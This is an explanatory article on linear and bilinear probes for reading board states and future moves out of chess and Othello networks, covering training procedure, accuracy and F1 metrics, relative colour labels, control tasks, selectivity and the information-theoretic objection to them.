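# Linear probes on chess networks: reading out the board and future moves, and the controls that give the results meaning

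## What is a linear probe, and what is there to probe in a chess network?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to predict some property of the network's input. A chess network outputs a move, which doesn't show which piece stands on f3 or which move is likely to follow two turns later. A probe tests whether the activations contain such facts in a form that a single matrix can recover.

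The name comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached linear classifiers to many layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. Their probes predicted the same set of image classes as the networks, but they noted that any other set of labels would work. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's 2021 review of the method, traces the idea to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that language software assigns to words.

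Most probing research since then has been on language, where it depends on properties that people have already annotated. In chess, a short program can replay any game and report what is on each square, whether a piece is under attack and which moves are legal, and a strong engine can supply the best continuation. Researchers can therefore label millions of positions with almost no manual work.

### Moves, puzzles and ratings

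Chess notation names each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row, from a1 to h8. A move takes a piece from a source square to a target square. In this report, "move" means one move by one side, which chess players often call a ply or half-move. So the third move from a position is made by the same player as the first, after the opponent's reply.

A puzzle is a position in which the player to move has exactly one winning move. It comes with a principal variation, the sequence of best moves for both sides from that position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which White must put a knight on g6. Black's only response is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third move of the principal variation, and a probe that predicts it from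 the puzzle position is a future-move probe.

Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three quarters of the points in their games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans, though this varies somewhat between rating systems. Elo describes how well a network plays, and it can also be the label that a probe predicts.

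### Layers, activations and the policy head

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, transforms it with learned weights and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces are called its activations. They depend on the input position, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens and keeps one vector for each. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a small network known as an MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector already there. This running vector is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, in essence, as

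hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + attention output + MLP output

where hₖ is the vector after layer k. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which some networks apply to the residual stream itself.) Because layers add to the vector and do not replace it, information from an early layer can persist to the end, and a probe on the residual stream has access to everything that the layers so far have contributed. That makes it the usual place to attach one.

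The output stage of a network built to choose moves is the policy head, which turns the final activations into a score for every move. Many chess networks also have a value head, which uses the same activations to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

### Networks that receive moves and networks that receive the board

Chess networks fall into two kinds based on what they had to learn on their own, and this difference affects what a probe can reveal.

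A move-list network receives only the moves played so far. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two such networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the online platform Lichess. Their input is the text of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with one token per character, and they were trained only to predict the next character. Karvonen gave them no board or rules, yet 99.8% of the larger network's moves were legal. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained networks on moves written as a source square followed by a target square, such as g1f3.

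Neither notation shows where all the pieces are. "Nf3" gives the piece but not the square it left, while "g1f3" gives both squares but not the piece. To know whether the knight is still on f3 twenty moves later, one has to check every move since then that involved that square. Karvonen points out that the board is not a linear function of this input. A linear function would add a fixed contribution for each character regardless of the others, but a move's effect on the board depends on the moves before it. If a linear probe recovers the exact position from some layer, then the layers below it have done most of the computation needed to track the pieces.

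Besides the board, a probe can look for player skill. Karvonen trained probes to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The input contains no ratings, so the only clue is the quality of the moves.

A board-input network receives the current position directly. Examples are AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself; Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which began as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero; and Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players at different skill levels. The input format varies. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies a 270-million-parameter network that takes the position as a line of text in FEN, a standard notation that lists the contents of the board row by row. This is still a board-input network, because the text gives the current contents of every square.

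For such a network, a probe that finds the knight on f3 shows only that the network has kept that part of its input. The interesting labels are facts that must be worked out from the position, and plans. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2 using 172 yes-or-no concepts covering control of squares, king and queen safety, tactical patterns and positional structure. Jenner and colleagues looked in Leela for later moves in the best line of play.

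The version of Leela they studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its input includes twelve 8×8 grids, one for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands. A few more grids encode information such as castling rights. The grids distinguish the player to move from the opponent, rather than White from Black, and the board always appears from the side of the player to move. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own vector of 768 numbers at every layer, and a researcher can attach a probe to h4 alone. The tokens in Karvonen's networks are characters, so a probe has to read everything about the board from a single vector of 512 numbers. Not every network that takes the board as input has a token for each square. Monroe and colleagues note that Maia-2 forms its tokens from the channels of an image-style network, and these tokens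 do not correspond to single squares.

Leela's policy head preserves the division into squares. It computes a "source" vector and a "target" vector for each square, and scores a move by taking the dot product of its starting square's source vector and its ending square's target vector. This gives 64×64 scores. The network removes the scores for illegal moves and converts the rest into probabilities. (Pawn promotions need extra machinery.) This design suggests looking for information about a move on its two squares. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports supporting evidence from BT4, a newer Leela network, where the information that matters for a move gathers on its source and target squares as the layers progress.

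### Linear and bilinear probes

A linear probe takes one activation vector h and computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row for each label, b is a vector of constants, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Each row of W is a direction in activation space, and the further h extends in that direction, the higher that label's score. In Karvonen's probes, a square has 13 states (empty, or one of six piece types in either colour), so the probe for one square has 13×512 = 6,656 weights. To predict a quantity such as a rating, removing the softmax gives a linear regression.

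Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers run the network on many positions, record its activations, compute the true labels, and adjust W and b to fit the probe's predictions to those labels. They then measure accuracy on positions the probe has not seen. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting the probe is a convex optimisation problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the best solution.

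The method depends on restricting the probe to one matrix. A list of moves determines the position completely, so in one sense the input already contains the information about the board, and no layer can add to it. A powerful enough probe could replay the game itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Layers differ in how accessible they make the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same image as a dump of hexadecimal digits. The digits hold at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion in time to escape only from the picture. Because a linear probe does so little computation of its own, its success is evidence about the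 form in which the network holds the information.

Some questions concern a pair of vectors. Which square will matter next, given that a knight is about to land on g6? A linear probe that looks at one square at a time cannot take the other into account. A bilinear probe scores the pair through a learned matrix A:

score(i, j) = hᵢᵀ A hⱼ

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activation vectors of squares i and j. With j fixed, a softmax over all 64 values of i turns the scores into a probability for each square. Hewitt and Liang used probes of this form on sentences, to predict which word another word depends on grammatically. Jenner and colleagues used them on Leela to go from the target square of the first move to the target square of the third. They built A as the product UᵀV of two matrices of 32 rows each, which cuts the number of weights from 589,824 to 49,152. An attention module compares two tokens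 by the same kind of calculation, so the probe asks for nothing that a Leela layer could not compute in a single step.

### Three claims behind one accuracy

Karvonen's best board-state probe classifies 99.6% of squares correctly. Readers might take a figure like this as support for three separate claims: that the board state can be decoded from the activations, that the network learned to represent it during training, and that the network uses it to choose moves. Each claim needs its own evidence.

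Decodability is the weakest of them and the one a probe tests directly. The probe's accuracy still needs a point of comparison, because a probe can score well by guessing common labels or memorising its training examples. Control tasks measure memorisation by giving the probe random labels, which it can learn only by memorising. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Barez and colleagues observe that the information may be absent, or may be present in a form too complicated for the probe.

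Showing that training put the information there requires a comparison with an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on images of handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. In chess, Karvonen's probes reach about 75% accuracy on networks with random weights, so most of the 99.6% they reach on the trained network does not come from training. The gap is much wider for the third-move target square in Leela, where Jenner and colleagues report 92% with the trained network and 15% with a random copy. Networks that take the board as input should also be compared with a probe on the raw input, since the probe may be able to read the answer directly from the position.

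A probe's accuracy can't establish whether the network uses the information. As Belinkov explains, researchers train the probe after the network, and the probe's success depends only on the activations, not on what later layers do with them. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which may remain in the residual stream without affecting anything downstream. Evidence that the network uses the information has to come from interventions, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted.

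Philosophers draw a similar distinction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes from Harding three conditions for saying that an activation pattern represents something: it carries information about the thing, it influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it can be wrong. Standard probing provides evidence only about the first. A chess network would meet the third if its activations placed a bishop on a square the bishop had already left, and the network then output a bishop move from that square.

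This kind of argument follows earlier work on Othello, a simpler board game. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a move-list network, on the game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) divides the argument into steps: probes recover the board from the network's activations, the same kind of probe fails on a network with random weights, and changing only the activations can shift the predicted moves towards those that would be legal on the altered board. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. For example, Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 move-list networks on chess and concluded that in most of them the board their probes extracted played no causal role in predicting the next move.

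## How is a board-state probe trained, step by step?

A board-state probe is a set of 64 linear classifiers, one for each square, that all take the same activation vector as input. Training a probe requires games, a choice of activations to record, a program that computes the true board, and a fitting routine. The main example here is Karvonen's move-list networks, because both the networks and the probing code are public.

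### Choosing games and recording activations

The games should be new to the network, because it may have memorised parts of its training games, and its activations on them might not be typical. Karvonen used 10,000 games to fit the probes and another 10,000 to test them, all outside the network's training data. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer chess network on games played on Lichess in June 2023. They set aside 120,000 games from 2013 for evaluation and made sure no game appeared in both sets.

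The next step is to run each game through the frozen network. Every character is a token in Karvonen's networks, so a game of 680 characters produces 680 vectors of 512 numbers at each layer. Many of these vectors are awkward for a board-state probe because they come from characters in the middle of a move.

In the text "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", the "N" commits White to a knight move, but five different knight moves are still possible. Even after "Nf" the move is unfinished, so the text is between two board positions. Karvonen's public code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, labels every character of a move with the board as it stood before that move. This makes the label well defined, but the activations may not match it, because the network is predicting the rest of the move at these characters and its activations may already contain part of the next position.

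Recording at the full stop after a move number avoids the problem. At the "." in "2.", both players have completed their first moves, and the network has to predict the first character of White's next move. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024), a blog post that came before the paper, describes recording White's turns at every full stop. Black's moves have no number in front of them, so for Black's turns the recording point is the space just before the move.

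Davis and colleagues instead used a network that represents each move as one token for the starting square, one for the ending square and, when a pawn promotes, one for the new piece. They recorded the last five tokens of every game so that the data would include each phase of a move. Their probes therefore have to work in the middle of a move as well as between moves, which is a harder test than Karvonen's. Because games vary in length, the recorded positions also come from different points in play.

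Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. They don't know in advance where the board will be easiest to read, so they usually record the residual stream after every layer and fit a separate set of probes to each. In Karvonen's two networks, the best layers were the 6th of 8 and the 12th of 16. In Davis and colleagues' 12-layer network, probe performance peaked between layers 7 and 8.

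### Computing the labels

The code in *chess_llm_interpretability* gets the true board from python-chess, an open-source library that implements the rules of chess. It replays the moves one at a time and, after each move, stores the board as an 8×8 grid of whole numbers from −6 to 6. Zero is an empty square, positive numbers are White's six types of piece, and negative numbers are Black's. These 13 values are the classes the probe is trained to distinguish.

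With a different labelling function, the same loop can train a probe for pinned pieces, attacked squares, squares White can legally move to, or the board as it stood 25 moves earlier.

### Fitting 64 classifiers

Karvonen fitted one softmax classifier per square without the constant term b, so each classifier's only parameters are the 512 × 13 weights of its matrix. The 64 classifiers have 425,984 weights in total at one layer, and 3,407,872 over the 8 layers of the smaller network.

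As a small example, suppose the activation vector has three numbers instead of 512, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe for f3 has three classes instead of 13. Each class's score is the dot product of its row of weights with h.

| Class for f3 | Weights | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | (0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.7% |
| White knight | (1.5, −0.5, 1) | 4 | 93.6% |
| White pawn | (1, 0.5, −1) | 1 | 4.7% |

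The softmax raises e to the power of each score, giving 1, 54.6 and 2.7, then divides each by their sum, 58.3, to get probabilities. The probe predicts the class with the highest probability, a white knight.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct class. The loss is −ln 0.936 = 0.07 if f3 holds a white knight and −ln 0.017 = 4.07 if it is empty. Gradient descent adds a small multiple of h to the row for the correct class and subtracts smaller multiples from the other rows, in proportion to the probability each one received. When f3 is empty, one update with a step size of 0.1 raises the score for "empty" from 0 to 0.52 and lowers the score for "white knight" from 4 to 3.51.

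The full procedure repeats this for all squares over many positions. Karvonen trained the probes with AdamW, a common refinement of gradient descent, using a learning rate of 0.001 and five passes through the training games. According to the notes in *chess_llm_interpretability*, training probes on the 8-layer network takes about ten minutes on an inexpensive graphics card.

Training data is plentiful. If each game supplies 30 of White's turns, 10,000 games give 300,000 activation vectors, about 45 for every weight in one square's classifier. But these examples are far from independent, which affects how the test set has to be built.

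### Splitting the data by game

Keeping all positions from a game in the same set, either training or test, prevents a probe from scoring well on the test set by memorising individual games. Most moves change only two squares, so consecutive positions usually agree on 62 of their 64 labels. Their activations are likely to be similar too, because the network has processed almost the same text. If a researcher instead set aside a random fifth of all positions for testing, nearly every test position would have close neighbours in the training set, and a probe could score well by memorising them.

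Splitting by game still leaves some overlap, because many games start with the same opening moves. Karvonen found that, in a random sample of 100 games the network had played, all had diverged from every game in the network's training data by the tenth turn (20 moves). Before that point, the same position can easily appear in both the probe's training and test games. This overlap seems to matter little for board-state probes, since Karvonen reports that accuracy did not change when the training data left out the first five moves of each game.

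### Why accuracy flatters a probe

The simplest score is the share of squares that the probe classifies correctly. A chess game starts with 32 empty squares, and captures only add to them, so always answering "empty" is right on at least half the squares. With 20 pieces left, it is right on 44 of 64, or 69%. Many occupied squares are also easy to guess, because pawns often stay on their starting squares for much of the game and a castled king tends to stay in its corner.

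A probe with high accuracy per square can also get a fair number of boards wrong. Karvonen's best probe is 99.6% accurate per square, which means an average of 0.26 errors per board. If errors fell on squares independently, 0.996⁶⁴ = 77% of boards would be completely correct. If no board had more than one error, the figure would be 74%, and if the errors were concentrated in a few very bad boards, it would be higher. Accuracy per square is the same in all these cases, so the share of completely correct boards is worth reporting separately.

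The F1 score deals with the problem of common classes. It combines two quantities for one type of piece. Precision is the share of the probe's reported queens that really are queens, and recall is the share of real queens that the probe reports. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 test positions each contain one white queen. A classifier that never predicts a queen is right on 63 of every 64 squares, an accuracy of 98.4%. Its recall is zero and its precision is undefined, so its F1 is zero by the usual convention. A better classifier finds 90 of the 100 queens but also predicts a queen on 30 squares that have none. It is wrong on 40 of the 6,400 squares, so its accuracy is 99.4%. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.90, which gives an F1 of only 0.82.

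Karvonen reports F1 separately for each type of piece. In the trained 8-layer network, it ranges from 0.973 for the opponent's rooks to 0.998 for the player's own king, so the high overall accuracy doesn't come only from empty squares. F1 also has to be compared with a baseline, because some pieces are easier to guess from where they usually stand. In the same table, F1 on an untrained copy of the network is 0.82 for empty squares, 0.68 for the player's own king and 0.49 for the player's own bishops.

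If the average across classes is weighted by how often each class occurs, empty squares again get most of the weight. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) leaves empty squares out of the score, so a method that reports no pieces gets zero. The paper's linear probe on the chess network scored 0.98 by this measure.

### White and black, or mine and yours

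The steps so far label each piece as White or Black. Probing work on Othello shows that this choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works at all.

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and a move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the 8-layer Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, then fitted probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes misclassified 20.4% of tiles, compared with about 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. A non-linear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, misclassified only 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

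"Emergent World Representations" split its data by shuffling individual pairs of an activation and a tile's true state, not by game, so test examples could have close neighbours in the training set. That probably doesn't explain the non-linear probe's accuracy, because the same probe, with the same kind of split, still misclassified more than 25% of tiles on the untrained network.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network, changing only the labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means a disc belonging to the player about to move, and kept "empty". Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy on 1,000 held-out games. With the original labels, linear probes peaked at about 75% and non-linear ones at 98.7%. The network represented the board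 linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it was.

The two kinds of label are related by an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A disc is "yours" when either it is black or Black is to move, but not both.

| | White to move | Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| White disc | mine | yours |
| Black disc | yours | mine |

A linear probe can't compute this function. Suppose that the activations contain a number m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number s, which is +1 when White is to move and −1 when Black is. The disc is white when m and s have the same sign. A linear probe would need a score am + bs + k that is positive for white discs and negative for black ones:

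- mine, White to move: a + b + k > 0
- yours, Black to move: −a − b + k > 0
- mine, Black to move: a − b + k < 0
- yours, White to move: −a + b + k < 0

Adding the first two lines gives k > 0, and adding the last two gives k < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies all four. The same contradiction arises for a softmax probe, because the difference between its scores for white and black is also a linear function of the activations.

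The 75% accuracy is about what a probe would get by identifying every empty tile and guessing the colour of the rest at random. Empty tiles are the same under both codings, and they are easy to find because a tile in Othello stays occupied once someone has played there. On average about 30 of the 64 tiles are empty, or 47%, so such a probe would be right 47% + 53%/2 = 73.5% of the time.

It also suggests how the non-linear probe succeeded. The product of m and s equals |m + s| − 1, and a hidden layer needs only two units to compute an absolute value. Karvonen notes that Nanda guessed the non-linear probe combined "I am playing white" with "this square has my colour" in this way. If so, the probe did part of the computation that Li and colleagues had attributed to the network.

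A relative coding makes sense for a network that predicts moves for both sides. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so one set of weights can find the legal moves for whichever player is next. As supporting evidence, Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's.

The coding also works in other networks. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (*MetaOthello*, 2026) trained new networks on standard Othello and several variants, including one where a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs and another where it removes trapped discs from the board. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty recovered the board in each game.

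### Two ways to get relative labels in chess

The researcher can apply the relative coding by relabelling the data. At Black's turns, the researcher swaps the colours so that a black knight becomes "my knight", then fits one set of 64 classifiers to all turns together. Nanda and colleagues describe their Othello labels this way.

The other way is to keep the colours and fit separate probes for White's and Black's turns. When White is to move, every white piece is "mine" and every black piece is "yours", so the two codings differ only in their class names, and fitting either one gives the same weights and accuracy. The same is true at Black's turns, with the names reversed. In the equations above, s is constant for each probe, so the probe can read the colour directly from m.

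Karvonen used this second method. The labels in *chess_llm_interpretability* are plain white and black pieces, and the probe is relative because it trains only on activations from one player's turns. Covering both players takes a second group of 64 classifiers, which doubles the total to 851,968 weights per layer, but it removes the need to assume that the network uses the same direction for "my knight on f3" whichever side is playing. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the issue without a second group by recording only the token just before White's move, so their results don't cover Black's turns.

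When Karvonen instead fitted a single white-or-black probe to all turns, accuracy fell to 86%, from 98% or more with the separate probes. The loss is smaller than in Othello, presumably because chess pieces never change colour and their location often indicates which colour they are. For example, a piece on White's back row is usually white, whoever is to move.

Linear probes can also work with absolute colours. Davis and colleagues used the 13 absolute classes for activations from both players' turns, and their linear probes still decoded the board reliably. The exclusive-or argument applies to a network that encodes only relative colour, but a network could also encode absolute colour in a separate direction.

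A low score from a linear probe can mean that the researcher picked the wrong labels. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give the example of a network that computes gravity and stores the squared distance between two objects. A linear probe for the distance would fit poorly, while one for the squared distance would fit perfectly, even though each quantity determines the other.

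With the right labels, Nanda and colleagues could also train a probe on Othello to find the tiles that the latest move had flipped. Its F1 score, which they used because most tiles do not flip on any given move, was 0.97. They also compared the earliest layer at which the board-state probe got all 64 tiles right with the earliest layer at which the network correctly predicted the legal moves. From about the middle of the game onwards, the network sometimes predicted the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the probe could read the full board, and this became more common towards the end. The probe's accuracy also dropped in the endgame. One possible explanation is that, with few empty tiles left, the network can find the legal moves by simpler means that do not require the whole board.

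## What is a control task, and what does it show?

A control task keeps the real task's inputs and set of labels but assigns the labels to the inputs at random, so a probe can score well only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang introduced the method for language networks in 2019 to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. It has become a standard check, and the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues puts reporting a control-task baseline first in its list of methodological standards for probing.

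### Two explanations for one score

A common probing task in language is to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. Hewitt and Liang did this with ELMo, a network that turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it. Suppose a probe reads the vector for "bark" and correctly outputs "verb". The vector may contain a direction that marks verbs in general, or the probe may have learned to identify the word "bark" and output the tag it usually had in the probe's training data. This shortcut works well because most English words rarely change their part of speech, but its success shows little about the network except that its vectors identify words.

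Before 2019, researchers disagreed about which kind of probe to use, but nobody had systematically tested how much each kind could memorise. Some preferred linear probes because these find only information that is easy to extract. Others preferred probes with one or more hidden layers, because a network might encode a property non-linearly. Hewitt and Liang pointed out that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn as well as on the representation it is given.

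### Building the control

The control task has two ingredients, which Hewitt and Liang call structure and randomness. Structure means that the label depends only on the word, so "bark" has the same label in every sentence. Randomness means that each word's label comes from a separate random draw. If C(v) is the label drawn for word v, the correct output for a sentence of T words is

f(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

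Hewitt and Liang drew the labels in the proportions in which the real tags occur, so that common tags stay common in the control.

Here is a small version with three tags and two sentences, "the dogs bark" and "the bark peels".

| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
| dogs | noun | determiner |
| bark | verb in one sentence, noun in the other | verb |
| peels | verb | noun |

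No fact about English helps predict that the control tag for "dogs" is "determiner". The probe has to learn each word's control tag separately, which requires identifying the word from its vector.

Now consider a "probe" that is only a look-up table. It returns the most frequent tag for each word in its training data and "noun" for any other word. Suppose that 90 of 100 test words occurred in training and 10 are new. On the real task, ambiguous words cause 4 errors among the 90, and 6 of the 10 new words are nouns, so the table is 92% accurate. On the control task, it gets all 90 known words and perhaps 3 of the 10 new ones right, so it is 93% accurate.

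Selectivity is the difference between the two:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The look-up table has a selectivity of −1 point, despite its 92% accuracy. If another probe scored 97% on the real task and 60% on the control, its selectivity would be 37 points, and memorising words would be a poor explanation of its success. The highest expected score on a control task is the share of test words that occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

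A control task can measure how much a probe memorises only if each word keeps the same random label in training and test. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border from language networks' vectors for the countries' names. For their control, they shuffled the labels across all the country pairs. The training labels then had no link to the test labels, so a probe could not predict the test labels however much it memorised. Control accuracy was between 49% and 52% for all six networks, which is about chance, while accuracy on the real task was 81% to 87%. Their selectivity figures therefore measure how far the probes were above chance, not how much they could memorise.

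### Which probes are selective?

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English text with 45 part-of-speech tags. They also tested a harder task, predicting which word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The control for this task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probes for this task score pairs of words, and the simplest of them is bilinear.

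| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
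| Dependency | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer, with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the probe with a hidden layer has more than a million. The larger probe's low selectivity shows that it could have memorised the real tags, though not that it did, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo.

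Linear probes also memorise. An accuracy of 71.2% on 45 arbitrary labels is far above chance, probably because a small number of very common words make up much of any text. The bilinear probe's 82.4% looks worse still, but its control task has only three rules to choose from, so selectivity on the two tasks isn't directly comparable. (The text of Hewitt and Liang's paper gives 16.7 as the bilinear probe's default selectivity. Their table of results assigns that figure to the version with dropout, and the default is 6.6.)

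Hewitt and Liang then tried several ways of limiting the probes. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the part-of-speech probe's accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task, but by 12.2 on the control. Limiting the rank of a linear probe's matrix, which forces all its outputs to depend on a few directions in activation space, had a similar effect. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped at the right setting, but that setting was hard to guess in advance. Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech, since learning a general rule takes fewer examples than memorizing thousands of separate words, but it greatly reduced accuracy on the real dependency task.

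Dropout, which switches off a random share of a probe's inputs or hidden units during training, was then the most popular method. It made the bilinear probe much more selective but didn't consistently help probes with hidden layers. Stopping training early made little difference to selectivity on parts of speech but improved it for hidden-layer probes on dependencies. Closing the gap between a classifier's training and test accuracy, the usual purpose of such methods, is the wrong target here. The test text uses mostly the same words as the training text, so a probe that has memorised a label for each word will do well on both.

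### Comparing with an untrained network

A random-network baseline keeps the real labels and swaps the trained network for a copy with random weights, to test whether training made the information easier to decode. A control task tests whether the probe could have reached its score by memorising, and it can be run on a trained or an untrained network.

The random-network baseline and the control task can lead to different conclusions. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained layer of the same type. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the untrained one, so by the random-network baseline, training added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained layer relied much more on recognising words, and that the probe on the trained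 layer must have used something else to reach a similar score. The reverse happened with dependencies. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.5% on ELMo's first layer and 86.5% on the untrained one, a clear benefit from training, yet its selectivity on the trained layer was −1.0.

A random-network baseline's result also depends on which weights are random. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reset every weight in GPT-2. The accuracy of a linear part-of-speech probe fell from 89.6% to 38.8%, while always guessing the most common tag would have scored 12.6%.

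Even random layers can raise a probe's accuracy if they have good inputs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo's word embeddings alone and got 91.3% accuracy on parts of speech. An untrained layer on top of the embeddings raised this to 95.7%, and the trained layer raised it to 97.8%. The untrained layer mixes in information about neighbouring words, which the probe can learn to use. So about two thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the embeddings came from the architecture and the probe, without any training of the layer.

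Belinkov describes another comparison, which he developed with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained a network on data in which the property being probed for had the same value in every example, so learning it would not help the network do its task. Probes could still sometimes predict the property from the network's activations. Comparison with a random network would not reveal this problem, because training did make the information decodable, but only as a side effect of learning something else.

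### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the question behind control tasks. They propose that probing should estimate mutual information, the number of bits that a representation R provides about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A network can't add information to a sentence or a list of moves. If it gives every sentence different vectors, it doesn't lose any either, because one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. We therefore know before training a probe that the vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence.

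Under this definition, a probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. There is also no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the structure in the representation. But Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and none about the network. They acknowledge that many researchers actually want to know how easily a probe can extract the information, and they call for a rigorous definition of this "ease of extraction" but don't supply one.

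They also offer an alternative to the control task. A control function c degrades the representation and leaves the labels alone. Theirs replaces each vector, which depends on the whole sentence, with a vector that depends only on the word. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

They estimated the gain for BERT, a language network from Google, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. A probe on word-only vectors reduces it to 0.39 bits and a probe on BERT's vectors reduces it to 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. Most of the information needed to tag a word is therefore in the word itself, which also explains why the control task matters so much for this label. On grammatical dependencies, where context matters more, the gain reached 12% in English.

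In six of the eleven languages, the estimated gain on parts of speech was slightly negative. In Turkish, for example, the probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT's vectors and only 0.23 with word-only vectors. Under the theory, the gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes, with limited training data, could not extract all the information in the vectors. This is good evidence that ease of extraction matters, since it affected the estimates even with probes chosen to be as powerful as possible.

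### Is memorisation a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks directly, pointing out that the best solution to one is a look-up table with no learned weights, and that the task removes the ambiguity that makes real language interesting. They ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, when people learn a language partly by memorising words.

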